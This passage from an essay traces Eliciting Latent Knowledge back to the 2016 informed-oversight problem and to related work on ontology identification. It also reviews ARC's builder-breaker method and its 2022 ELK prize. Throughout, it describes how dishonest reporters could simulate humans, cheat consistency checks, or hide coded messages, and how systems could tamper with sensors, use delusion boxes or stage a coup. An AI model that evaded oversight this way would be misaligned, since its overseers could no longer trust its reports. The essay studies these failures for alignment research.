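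The simulator takes the predictor's estimate that the diamond will look safe half the time and infers the cause as a person would. It assigns equal probability to tampering and a genuine defence, so it reports each in about 25 per cent of cases. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the picture, whereas independent events with these probabilities would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. The translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases, a genuine defence in 1 per cent, and both in about 0.5 per cent, which is the rate expected if the two are independent.

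A penalty on such patterns could therefore count against the simulator even if nobody knew which plans involved tampering. A dishonest reporter would also have to keep its answers consistent across many situations, without information about which ones the trainers would compare. Police use the same principle when they question two suspects separately.

A reporter can learn to pass consistency checks by starting with the simulator's answers, finding the correlations that would look suspicious, and adjusting the answers to remove them. It could even look more consistent than the translator, because the translator does not adjust its answers to suit mistakes in the human model.

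To make these adjustments, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations about the video are wrong. Running the whole predictor many times to find out could take more computation than honest translation, but a model of intermediate size might be good enough. If the human net has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N, the predictor has size 10¹²N, and computation is proportional to size, the reporter can run the intermediate model a million times with 1/500,000 of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

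Christiano and colleagues call their argument against these checks "very far from watertight". They suspect that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. But they leave open whether some check makes cheating much harder than translation.

| Penalty on | Reporter that can defeat it | Hope that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator, when translation takes a longer program | Little on its own, more in combination |
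| Computation time | A human simulator, when the training questions need little inference | A dataset of suitably hard questions |
| Late-computed variables | A reporter that stops once it is clear what people will believe | It may contain a translator that people can extract |
| Working with many predictors | A simulator that recognises its own predictor | Significant if the predictor is much more complex than the reporter |
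| Inconsistency | A reporter that adjusts its answers to pass the checks | A check that is too expensive to cheat |

Christiano and colleagues say that if they had to use these methods at short notice, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and data, and reject a plan if any reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that fails on new plans will most likely give the answer a person would give, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This approach fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. It also fails if all the reporters are human simulators, because they will all answer that the plan is safe.

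### Precedents from 2016

The operator's advantage over the observer is the clearest link to the older problem, because the agent had the same advantage over its overseer in the cases of the copied essay and the hidden message. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which an operator encrypts a text that an equally clever observer would need exponentially long to recover. This gap caused the trouble in the 2016 problem, but in ELK it is useful at first because a trusted operator can supply answers that an observer could not.

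The counterexample to the complexity penalty also has a precedent in Christiano's 2016 worry that a separate explainer might need to be much more sophisticated than the agent it explained. A translator for a large predictor has the same difficulty. ELK adds a competing reporter that gives the right answers in training without translating, so training may select that reporter even if a translator is possible to build.

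Training against consistency checks can favour a reporter that evades them. Similarly, training a system to act and to explain its actions separately could favour copying that leaves no readable trace. By contrast, the shortcut that stops once people's beliefs are settled and the simulator that memorises its predictor have no obvious counterpart in Christiano's game or in Taylor and colleagues' discussion of informed oversight.

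The human simulator and ontology mismatch have closer precedents elsewhere. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry described essentially the same simulator, though it wasn't about informed oversight. The earliest account of the mismatch that Christiano and colleagues know of is Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which proposes matching the states of two models by how they behave. If someone has tampered with the sensors to make an empty room appear to contain a diamond, this method may match the empty room to the human idea of a room with a diamond, because that match reproduces what people would expect to see.

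Taylor and colleagues also came close to describing the mismatch in 2016, but in a different part of their agenda. To give a system goals about the world instead of its sensors, they suggested learning a measure of distance between possible worlds. Under this measure, worlds should change slowly over time, and worlds that are close together should respond similarly to the same inputs. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later contest proposal based on a similar intuition, which would penalise a reporter if a small change in the world greatly changed its answers. The 2016 agenda therefore contained relevant ideas about translation, but it applied them to specifying goals and did not use them in its section on overseeing an agent.

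## Whether solving one problem would solve the other

One way to test whether two problems are the same is to suppose that one is solved and check whether the other would be too. Computer scientists call this a *reduction*. If informed oversight and ELK each reduce to the other, they are the same problem. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Taylor and colleagues attempt these reductions, so the two below are reconstructions, except where a claim is credited to one of them.

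### From ELK to informed oversight

Suppose somebody has solved ELK, so the essay writer comes with a reporter that truthfully answers questions about what the writer knows. Before grading, the teacher asks the reporter whether the essay is copied. If the answer is yes, she gives it 0 instead of 9. An original essay still gets 6, so the writer now does best by writing its own.

The reports that Christiano suggested in 2016 could expose copying by naming a book for the teacher to check, but a writer that hadn't copied had no book to name and no way to prove its honesty. A trusted reporter can tell the teacher that the writer didn't copy. It can also help when an agent has flipped coins to fill the last digits of its cat picture. The agent can't prove that it did this, but the overseer can ask the reporter, and then score pictures without messages higher than pictures with them.

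Christiano and colleagues make a similar claim on a larger scale. *Outer alignment* is the task of finding a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise, which is close to what the 2016 overseer needs. In their example, an AI called Cakey is trained to bake cakes that people rate from 1 to 10, and becomes clever enough to stage a coup and force everybody to rate its cakes 10 forever. To avoid this, people would extract Cakey's knowledge of the world without training Cakey, and use ELK to ask whether the people in a predicted future are alive and safe. They would score futures on the answers and train a new system on the scores. Christiano and colleagues believe that much of the difficulty of this plan lies in ELK.

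For the overseer's scores to come out right, four things have to be true:

1. The agent represents the fact that makes its action bad.
2. The fact is unambiguous in the overseer's own terms.
3. The overseer thinks to ask about it.
4. Basing rewards on the answers does not train the agent to stop representing the fact.

A solution to ELK would reveal only what the model knows, and some of the signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list are more likely to be found in a predictor than in an essay writer. One sign that a model knows a fact is that the fact affects its loss. The diamond's location affects the predictor's loss because it affects what the camera will show later. But if the teacher never notices copying, whether an essay is copied has no effect on its grade, so training does not reward the writer for representing that fact.

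A hidden message doesn't affect the score either, though it is hard to deny that an agent knows a message it has just encrypted. In the oracle game, the agent earns its reward by using z, so this sign of knowledge is present. Another sign is missing, because a system trained only on binary strings doesn't know how people use words and couldn't understand a question about cheating. Christiano and colleagues don't require every sign, so these gaps don't prove that the agent is ignorant. But because of them, a method could count as a solution to ELK and still fail on some of the 2016 cases.

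The requirement that the fact be unambiguous causes trouble mainly for essays. In the oracle game, an answer either equals O(zxx) for some z of the right length or it doesn't. Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, which is plainly robbery, with one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years, which is a borderline case that ELK may get wrong. Similarly, a chapter with its words changed is plainly copied, but it is unclear whether an essay that takes its argument from one critic and its examples from three others counts as copied. If clear copies get 0, original essays 6 and doubtful ones 9, training will favour doubtful ones. The teacher could mark down anything doubtful, but critics are supposed to use other people's work, so she would also mark down good essays.

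Christiano and colleagues think borderline cases matter less for the uses they care about most. If it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and people can recognize that without a precise answer.

### Asking the right question

A reporter answers questions but doesn't have to volunteer information. The teacher knows to ask about copying, and the rule of the oracle game is stated in advance, but someone checking cat pictures has to think of the last digits before she can ask about them. She could ask whether anything about the picture would make her lower its score if she knew about it, but the reporter would then have to predict how she would judge facts she has never heard. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar question, how good an action's consequences are, to be far outside what they ask of ELK.

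They suggest that AI assistants could help find the right questions. For example, two systems could debate a decision and settle factual disputes by asking the reporter. The debater arguing against a picture would then have a reason to ask about hidden messages, but it would still have to think of asking.

Christiano and colleagues also have a rough proposal for turning plain facts into scores. You judge only what happens to you over the next 24 hours. For example, you prefer a future in which you eat to one in which you miss a meal, other things being equal. You choose the future version of yourself whose judgement you would most trust, and the AI predicts whom that person would choose. After many such steps, the AI acts on what the last person in the chain would want, so nobody has to ask it what is good in the long run. Small errors at each step could lead to a bad outcome, but they point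 out that people take much the same risk in ordinary life, where each day's choices affect who they become.

The 2016 game did not need this procedure because it gave the overseer U from the start. Its requirement is therefore broader than ELK's in one respect. Christiano and colleagues describe a person who watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer chose because it would lead her, five years later, to devote her time to making paperclips. Looking back, she can't see anything wrong with how she reached that decision. If an AI chose the advertisement knowing its effect, and that effect is a harm under U, the overseer in Christiano's game has failed, but a reporter that leaves out the manipulation has not failed at ELK, at least in the narrow form that Christiano and colleagues are trying to solve.

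They suggest comparing her with the versions of herself who saw other advertisements. Almost none of those versions would care about paperclips, so the outcome would look odd even if nobody could explain how the manipulation worked. Christiano and colleagues say this approach needs much more work. It also requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which may go beyond ELK.

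ELK is therefore not a simple generalisation of informed oversight. It requires a reporter to answer clear questions even when they are irrelevant to any action's score, but it doesn't require the reporter to reveal harms that the overseer has no clear question about.

### Training an agent not to know

Once the reporter's answers affect the reward, the writer is rewarded for copying in ways that it does not represent as copying. Suppose that, of 1,000 essays, 600 are original and score 6 each, 399 are copies that the writer represents as copies and score 0 each, and one is a copy that the writer does not represent as a copy and scores 9. Training makes the behavior that scored 9 more common, and eventually the reporter may answer truthfully, for thousands of copied essays, that the writer does not represent them as copies.

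ELK's condition on loss partly protects against this when the model is a predictor. If a predictor stopped representing thefts, it would make worse predictions about what the camera shows afterwards, and its loss would rise. But an essay writer can stop distinguishing copying from composing without getting worse grades. Arbital's condition on rewards doesn't help in this case either. A writer that doesn't represent the copying predicts that both its score and its utility will be 9, so the condition holds even though the user gets a worthless essay.

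The teacher might avoid this by questioning a separate predictor, as the vault's owner does. The predictor could forecast, for instance, what a librarian would find after ten years of searching. Its training would not use grades, so it would have no incentive to ignore copying. But it would not have the agent's private information. Given only the finished output, it could not detect a hidden message, or find z in the oracle game, any better than the overseer can. It could do better by reading the agent's internal state, but then training could favour agents whose internal state reveals nothing.

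Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that a realistic vault would contain other trained models, such as one that proposes actions, and that in practice they would care about ELK for each of them. They leave these models out because they don't think including them changes the basic picture. The complication matters for the 2016 cases, though, because the model that chooses the action in those cases is the one that has the missing fact.

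A solution to ELK would help a lot with informed oversight, but it would not be enough. It would work best on the oracle game, if the agent could understand the question. It would also work on hidden messages if somebody asked about them. It is least certain to work on plagiarism, because an agent can copy a book without representing what it is doing, and training on the answers may encourage that.

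### From informed oversight to ELK

Suppose instead that we have solved informed oversight. Answering a question can count as an action, so we can try to describe the reporter as an agent in Christiano's game. Its input x is the predictor's internal state and a question. Its output y is an answer, and U is 1 if the answer agrees with what the predictor knows and 0 if it doesn't. A solution would supply rewards that lead the agent to score as high on U as it can, which seems to mean answering truthfully.

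Whether this works depends on what we count as the agent. The game requires an overseer who is stronger than the agent, which is easy to arrange if the agent is the reporter alone, since a reporter may be a small program. The overseer also receives x, so she can look at the predictor's state herself. But suppose the reporter is a human simulator, which computes only what a person watching the video would believe. It never computes that the diamond is gone, so "safe" is the best answer it can give with the information it has, and giving that answer meets the 2016 standard.

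The rewards could also discourage the reporter from improving. If the overseer trusts a faked video, she gives a reward of 1 for the answer "safe" and 0 for "gone". The simulator cannot foresee her mistake, so these rewards are adequate for it. A reporter that had learned to read the predictor's state could foresee the mistake, and would lose a point each time it truthfully answered "gone". Training on these rewards therefore favours ignorance, much as it did for the essay writer.

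The other option is to count the predictor and the reporter as one agent, as the formal statement of ELK does by asking for a single model that does its original job and also answers questions. The combined agent does know that the diamond is gone, so a 2016 solution would have to get it to say so. But the overseer would then have to be stronger than the predictor, and ELK does not assume that the owner is. She can use AI assistants, but their total cost can't be much more than the cost of training the predictor.

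The reduction would work if she could use few resources to build an overseer who knew everything the predictor knew, which is roughly what Christiano had hoped to get from amplification. That overseer would grade answers correctly even when no unaided person could detect the tampering, so a human simulator would lose points and a truthful reporter would not.

The 2016 game comes very close to ELK's condition on answers if we restrict its actions to answers, let U measure whether they match what the machine knows, and drop informed oversight's main premise, that the overseer is stronger than the machine. ELK also has conditions on running time and performance. These were not part of the game, though Christiano cared about them in his other work on overseers.

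The premise that the overseer is stronger matters to most of the remedies proposed for the 2016 problem, even though the problem was that such an overseer can still lack the fact she needs. Those remedies relied on her being able to check that fact once she had it. In the Eliciting Latent Knowledge example, the vault's owner can't check a report of a theft when all her sensors show a diamond.

Removing the premise therefore changes the problem statement slightly but rules out most of the methods people had considered for the original problem.

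### The sandwich and the delusion box

MIRI's agenda contains a closer predecessor to the SmartVault than the plagiarised novel. In section 2.4, on "generalizable environmental goals", Taylor and colleagues consider a system meant to make sure that a person gets lunch. The trainers put objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good and the others as bad. Alternatively, somebody in the room presses a button whenever there is food. This training rewards the system for putting food in the room, but it would equally reward the system for fooling the camera, the scale and the person. Taylor and colleagues doubt that more elaborate sensors would be enough for a highly capable system, and Christiano and colleagues expressed the same doubt five years later.

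Taylor and colleagues describe earlier frameworks, by Dewey in 2011 and Hibbard in 2012, for agents that learn a utility function over states of the world instead of treating part of their input as a reward. The designers have to specify what a state of the world is, how plausible each utility function is initially, and how observations bear on which one is right. Everitt and Hutter had made progress on the role of observations by 2016, but the other two problems remained open. ELK could help with specifying states of the world, since an owner who can question a predictor does not need to design a format for describing them.

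The agenda's own proposal starts with a system that has already learned a model of the world with a very large number of possible states. A person puts a real sandwich in the room, and the trainers record which state the system thinks the world is in. Call this state G. They then look for a function φ that summarises any state S as a short list of numbers, and define the utility of S by how close its summary is to that of G:

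U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖.

The double bars denote distance, so a state with the same summary as G has the highest possible utility, 0. This works only if φ gives different summaries to real and fake sandwiches.

In one state, S_real, the system has put a sandwich in the room. In another, S_print, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. The sensors give the same readings in both states, but if the system moved the camera, it would see that the picture was only paper. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(S) predicts what the system would observe after any future actions. Such a φ would probably distinguish S_real from S_print.

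It would not work for a third state, S_box, in which the system has unplugged its camera and scale and connected itself to what Ring and Orseau call a "delusion box", a virtual world it has programmed. Inside the box, moving the camera shows the other side of a convincing sandwich. Every future observation can match what the system would see in S_real, so φ may give the two states the same summary. Taylor and colleagues concede that putting a sandwich in a room is probably easier than building a virtual world, but they think a system would be more likely to use a delusion box if its task were very difficult.

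Their remedy uses the path the system took to get there. Just before entering the box, in state S_before, the system may still be able to back out and see that there is no sandwich. S_before therefore leads to different predictions from S_real, so φ should place the two far apart. If φ must also be *slow*, so that its value can't jump from one moment to the next, then it has to place S_box close to S_before and therefore far from S_real.

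Suppose φ puts S_before 10 units from S_real and can change by at most 1 unit per step. S_box is then at least 9 units from S_real. If S_real is half a unit from G, its utility is −0.5, while S_box is at least 8.5 units from G and has a utility of −8.5 or lower. The system therefore prefers the sandwich.

The limit on jumps may not stop a gradual deception. A system could cut itself off from the room in twenty steps, each changing φ by half a unit, and cover all 10 units without breaking the rule. The limit also cannot be too strict, because it has to allow a real sandwich to arrive. Taylor and colleagues say the approach is worth exploring but still needs to be formalised. Christiano and colleagues sympathise with the intuition but have not managed to turn it into a promising way to attack ELK.

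They see ELK as a possible route to environmental goals, because truthful answers about the world could be used to define goals about it. It is less clear that solving environmental goals would solve ELK, since a system with a suitable φ might reliably deliver a sandwich but still be unable to report whether one is in the room.

### Ontology identification and the pointers problem

The SmartVault's translation problem is older than MIRI's 2016 agenda. Besides de Blanc's 2011 paper on ontological crises, Christiano and colleagues cite MIRI's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* and an Arbital entry on the ontology identification problem. In their summary, this work aimed to translate human goals, which people state in terms of their own model of the world, into goals stated in terms of an AI's model. The problem becomes a crisis when an agent's model changes as it learns. For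 example, an agent that has to protect a diamond may come to describe the room only in terms of fields, and must then work out what its goal refers to.

Christiano and colleagues consider a model trained by gradient descent rather than following an agent through such changes. They regard this as mostly a difference of framing. They are also less confident that a predictor's internals will resemble what people usually call a model of the world, which is one reason they prefer the broader term ELK. They acknowledge that ELK may be broad enough to bring in many other difficulties, so ontology identification might be more productive to work on.

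A larger difference is how much the translation has to cover. Earlier discussions often dealt with edge cases, where the translation had to be good enough to evaluate actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. Christiano and colleagues want good answers only in cases as straightforward as sensor tampering. They illustrate this with an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate. They would ask where the strawberry came from, rather than try to teach the AI which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, because that boundary is unclear. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. A strawberry that the AI assembled from atoms has no such history. The reporter may not be able to explain how the AI made it, but it must not report that somebody picked it.

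Another of their examples involves translating what the AI knows into a mistaken human concept. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests at a party catch flu, Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word to explain. If somebody poisoned the guests, the reporter should say that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues would not reject a method for failing here, though, because the idea of miasma is too poor to support clear statements.

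None of the three cases from 2016 needs this kind of translation, because the agent and the overseer can both have the concepts of a book, a message and a string of digits. The overseer lacks only information about what the agent did. Someone who knew exactly how two models of the world corresponded would still need access to the agent's internal state to find the hidden message.

Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* is closer to ELK, and Christiano and colleagues regard the underlying problem as the same. Unlike them, Yudkowsky focuses on errors in the data. They also differ on where the unwanted reporter gets its model of people. In Yudkowsky's version, the predictor's model of the world includes the human, so a reporter could reuse what the predictor already knows about people. Christiano and colleagues assume the reporter has to build its own model of a person.

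They make this choice because blocking the reuse may not be enough. Suppose an honest translator needs 500 units of complexity and a human simulator needs 300, of which it can reuse 250 from the predictor. The simulator then adds only 50 units. If trainers prevent the reuse, it adds 300, which is still less than the translator's 500. Christiano and colleagues add that their version also applies to predictors that contain no model of humans. They call the change a small step forward.

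John Wentworth's *pointers problem* is the problem of finding which things in the environment, or in another model of it, correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's model. For example, a person's wish to keep a diamond refers to something in her own model, and an AI serving her has to find what that thing corresponds to in the world or in the AI's model. Christiano and colleagues consider this problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification, with a framing about midway between the older discussions and ELK. They quote and share Wentworth's view that outer alignment "is mostly the pointer problem".

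Christiano and colleagues distinguish ELK more sharply from *model splintering*, the problem of carrying a reward function over from one model to another. The task there is to extend a partial translation that would already be good enough for straightforward questions. They call this the "other half" of ontology identification and deliberately set it aside.

| Problem | Overseer | Hidden fact | Output wanted | Success criterion | Central failure |
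|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed oversight | Stronger than the agent; scores its actions | Anything the agent knows that would change the score | A good action, perhaps with a report | The agent does as well by U as its information allows | A bad action that scores well |
| ELK | People who answer the training questions and may know less than the predictor | Anything the predictor knows that settles a clear question | Answers in ordinary language | No answer that the model clearly knows to be worse than another, at similar cost and performance | A reporter that says what a person would believe |
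| Generalizable environmental goals | People who label readings or press a button | Whether the sensors show what is in the room | A goal about the world | The system gives no high value to fooling its sensors | A delusion box |
| Ontology identification | None required; people supply goals in their own terms | What human concepts correspond to in the AI's model | A translation of those goals | The goals keep their meaning, even in unfamiliar states | A match that treats faked appearances as real |
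| Look where I'm pointing | A person who labels examples | What the person meant to label | A concept of the thing itself | The system tracks the thing and not the labelling | A model of how the person labels |
| Pointers problem | None required | What an agent's hidden variables correspond to | A correspondence between variables and the world, or another model | The variables refer to the right things | Goals that refer to the wrong things, or to nothing |

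## The builder-breaker method and what it yielded

In his 2016 post, Christiano posed a problem, suggested some remedies and explained what was wrong with each. He and his colleagues later turned this back-and-forth into a game with rules. A *builder* proposes a way to train a truthful reporter, and a *breaker* describes a possible world in which that training produces a misleading reporter. There are four tests of whether the game sharpened the older problem: did it eliminate proposals, draw distinctions that were missing in 2016, allow people outside ARC to take part, and lead to theorems or experiments?

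### The rules

A round has five steps. The simplest proposal for the SmartVault serves as the example.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case: the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case, which is the direct translator.
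4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is implausible, either by asking for more detail until a contradiction appears or by arguing that training would produce the wanted reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder has to find another strategy, but often gets to revise the description in step 3 first, borrowing ideas from the breaker's bad reporter.

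A test case includes only what could affect the outcome, such as how the predictor makes its predictions, and omits details like who is president. The builder also usually starts with a broad idea instead of a detailed strategy. The breaker tries to defeat every version of that idea at once, and the builder adds detail only if the breaker gets stuck. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because she expects she could formalise it. If nobody can make a vague counterexample precise when asked, the players have relied too much on intuition.

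Christiano and colleagues set aside some bad reporters because they think the ordinary techniques that help models generalise would deal with them. For example, a reporter could answer every question correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", and still get a perfect score if the training data came from other years. The human simulator is a better counterexample because it is a natural way to produce the training answers, which came from humans.

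To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. A theft from the vault can meet all three conditions. The model can predict how people talk about diamonds, the diamond is plainly gone, and the model predicted the picture correctly only because it had worked out that a fake would replace the stone.

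As in the problem statement, people judge what the model knew, and the builder can dispute their judgment. Christiano and colleagues can rely on these judgments because they look for clear failures. They would already consider a strategy very promising if it left only cases where people said "maybe that's a mistake, we're not sure".

### Why one bad case is enough

A strategy loses as soon as the breaker finds one plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method which works for AI at about human level could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. For example, a method that relies on people spotting any trick the AI tries could pass every test on systems that are worse at tricks than people are, then fail with little warning.

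They also think the worst case may be easier to work on. Researchers can test an idea against a simplified world in an afternoon, without waiting for an experiment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two researchers, Christiano and Xu, when it published the notice *ARC is hiring* in December 2021. In it, ARC reports that it can use pen and paper to rule out virtually every algorithm it thinks of, but that it is often unclear whether the same algorithm would work in practice.

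Christiano had already described essentially the same method earlier in 2021, in a post called *My research methodology*. Christiano and colleagues relate it to Yudkowsky's 2015 "methodology of foreseeable difficulties". They say they care more than he does about the daily process of research and less about the philosophy behind it, and are more open to strange counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely. They also do not claim that aligning powerful AI requires their method. For them, the method serves the role that proof serves in mathematics and experiment serves in the empirical sciences.

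They hoped the game would produce either a strategy that works on paper and is ready for testing, or a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible.

### What changed from 2016

Christiano was already acting as both builder and breaker in 2016. He proposed a separate explainer, then described an agent whose internal state the explainer could not interpret. When somebody proposed rewarding unpredictable output, he described an agent that fills its answers with random digits, which take little computation to produce. The older work was more exact in one respect, because anyone can count the queries in the oracle game, whereas the counterexamples in ELK usually depend on a claim that one imagined program is simpler or faster than another.

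Step 3 is the main addition. The 2016 discussion did not always separate three reasons a remedy could fail: the wanted behaviour was impossible, the agent could not find it, or the rewards favoured something else. In ELK, the builder has to say what an honest reporter would do in the breaker's test case. The two sides can then compare the wanted program with the unwanted one and ask which of them training would favour.

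The requirement that the model know better is also stricter than Taylor and colleagues' standard for a failure of oversight. Their standard covers an essay writer that copies text but does not internally represent it as somebody else's work. A breaker could not win with this example, because the model does not know that it is copying.

### The contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the builder-breaker game to the public in early 2022. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy, with a deadline of 15 February. An entry could qualify without solving ELK if it survived every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that a breaker would need to add something new to the test case to defeat it.

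That was still demanding, because the rules combined nine unfavourable features in a single world. Translating from the predictor's net to the human one could be arbitrarily complex and slow, while simulating a person took little computation. The predictor could have a short description even if running it took enormous computation. A model could sometimes predict what people would believe before it could predict what was true. Tampering might leave no clue that anyone could find, and might not resemble any tampering that people could detect. Contestants could also argue that some of these features were impossible or contradicted each other.

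If several people sent in the same idea during the contest, ARC might publish it with a counterexample that later entries also had to handle. Four people received smaller prizes for proposals they had made before the contest, and entries had to handle the counterexamples to those proposals too. ARC advised contestants that better data alone probably would not work, and that the training loss would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

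The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for a promising idea it had not considered. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it already knew, and the proposals converged more than it had expected.

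### Answers that carry information but are not true

When a theft leaves the picture unchanged, a direct translator's answers change but a human simulator's do not. Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state.

A reporter can defeat this by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose 100 plans lead to identical videos, and a person who saw the video would put the chance of a theft at 30 per cent. The reporter uses digits from the predictor's state as random numbers to report a theft for about 30 of the plans. Its answers vary, and each describes a world the person would find possible, but they are unrelated to which plans involve a theft. This counterexample is very close to Christiano's earlier reply about random digits. ARC already had it on its list, so the best of these proposals received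 honourable mentions.

The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter for useful answers, not merely varied ones. A second AI with limited computing power uses the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activations, and the reporter gets a higher reward when its answers help. A true answer might help, while a random one would not help much.

But the reporter could send the second AI a coded message, most easily by varying the wording of an answer without changing its meaning. Contestants could prevent that by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency. A reporter could still code a message in its answers about any facts that nothing else in the scene depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions about the moon could carry any of about a million messages. The trainers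 could avoid questions about the moon, but if a person can't tell whether someone tampered with the camera, the reporter can also answer "was there tampering?" either way, and it may use that answer as one more digit of its code.

Here the hidden message is a way for a reporter to earn its reward without translating anything, whereas in the MIRI agenda's cat pictures it was the offence the overseer had to catch. ARC was not sure a reporter could do this efficiently in general. It gave these entries prizes because it regarded the counterexample as a substantial extra assumption about the world.

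Abram Demski proposed a test based on counterfactuals. Suppose the reporter says the diamond is in the vault. The trainers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that gets the reporter to say the diamond is in a robber's bag, rerun the rest of the predictor's computation, and ask more questions, such as where the robber will go next. People then judge whether the new answers are plausible. If the reporter is a direct translator, the change moves the diamond in the predictor's model of the world, so the other answers should fit the diamond's new location.

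A dishonest reporter could monitor one fixed part of the predictor's computation. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as an instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is in the bag", and simulates what a person would say if that were true. Writing the instruction takes a smaller change than moving the diamond, so the procedure selects it, and the reporter's answers then pass every check.

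In 2016, people had hoped that rewarding information would help. Some contestants proposed a version of this, rewarding the reporter more when its answers help a person predict later video. ARC replied that the human simulator would do better at this than the translator. A person who reasons with her own model of the world predicts best when the answers she hears fit that model. The simulator has already seen the whole predicted video, so it can give the answers that would lead her to predict it.

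### Predictors without a convenient structure

Other proposals failed because the predictor might not be organised in the way they required. One, which won Sam Marks a prize, was to make the reporter continuous by penalising it for changing its answers a lot when the predictor's state has changed only a little. For example, a thief might block the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. The screen goes up in 1 second on the first attempt, then 0.5, then 0.25, and by the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. A translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened, but a simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" and is penalised.

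The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" changes the predictor's state only slightly but can greatly change the world it describes. The translator then has to make the sudden jumps, so the penalty can favour the simulator.

Six winning entries penalised the reporter for reading too much of the predictor. A translator might need only the few activations that record where the diamond is, while a simulator needs the whole video. But if the reporter can choose what to read, it can sometimes predict what people will believe from even fewer activations. If it always has to read the same ones, an honest reporter may miss the record of the diamond, because a predictor could store facts in the order it inferred them, so that this record has no fixed place.

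Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, among others, proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer questions but no longer to work out what a person would see. But the most compact summary may be the person's own picture of the world, including its errors, because that picture leaves out everything that means nothing to her. ARC did not know whether any program could compute such a summary efficiently, and it expected the best compressor in practice to translate honestly in some places.

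Another group proposed training reporters for a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last. The reporter for the least powerful predictor would probably be honest, and each later reporter would need only a small change. ARC compares this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. The proposal fails if a predictor acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that tracks individual cells might also start to track *gliders*, patterns that move across the grid. The reporter would need a new translation for the gliders, and it may be easier to add a human simulator for them. The reporter would then answer honestly about some of what the predictor knows and give the answers a person would give about the rest.

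### One assumption behind many defeats

Many of these counterexamples rely on the assumption that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. One family of proposals tried to detect simulators by how easily trainers could adapt them to predict human behaviour. A breaker can respond with a simulator whose code is too scrambled for anyone to adapt. Suppose a translator has a complexity of 500 and a simulator 300. Scrambling might add 50, but at 350 the simulator is still simpler. If the simulator had started at 480, the scrambled version would have been more complex than the translator.

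A reader of the original report asked why this assumption does not rule out every solution. If imitation always takes less compute, any training that favours translation must use extra compute, and ARC wants methods that add little. The answer was that the extra compute can go to the reporter. If the predictor takes 100 units of compute to train and the reporter takes 10, doubling the compute for the reporter raises the total only from 110 to 120. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts might make its predictions much worse, and a competitor who skipped that step would then have a better predictor.

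This lets the game continue, but it does not show that the assumption is realistic. For many proposals, the contest showed only that they fail if simulation is far easier than translation. Nobody measured the relative difficulty of the two in a real network as part of the contest, so a proposal that lost on this ground may still be worth trying.

### Forecasts and what followed

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to a solution or have a clear idea of what made ELK difficult. The contest did not produce a strategy that survived, but it did give a clearer sense of what makes particular strategies fail. The forecast is hard to score because they didn't specify how clear their idea of the difficulty had to be.

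The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was looking for a competitive way to align AI that works in every plausible situation, which is a broader goal than ELK. When asked how it differed from other organisations, ARC answered that most researchers at MIRI did not think this goal was achievable, at least without a philosophical breakthrough, while ARC was "perhaps" 50-50.

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. This estimate is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns whether a method exists rather than whether ARC will achieve a particular set of goals in time. Still, nobody at ARC was claiming in 2026 that the problem posed in 2021 was close to solved.

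### Objections to the method

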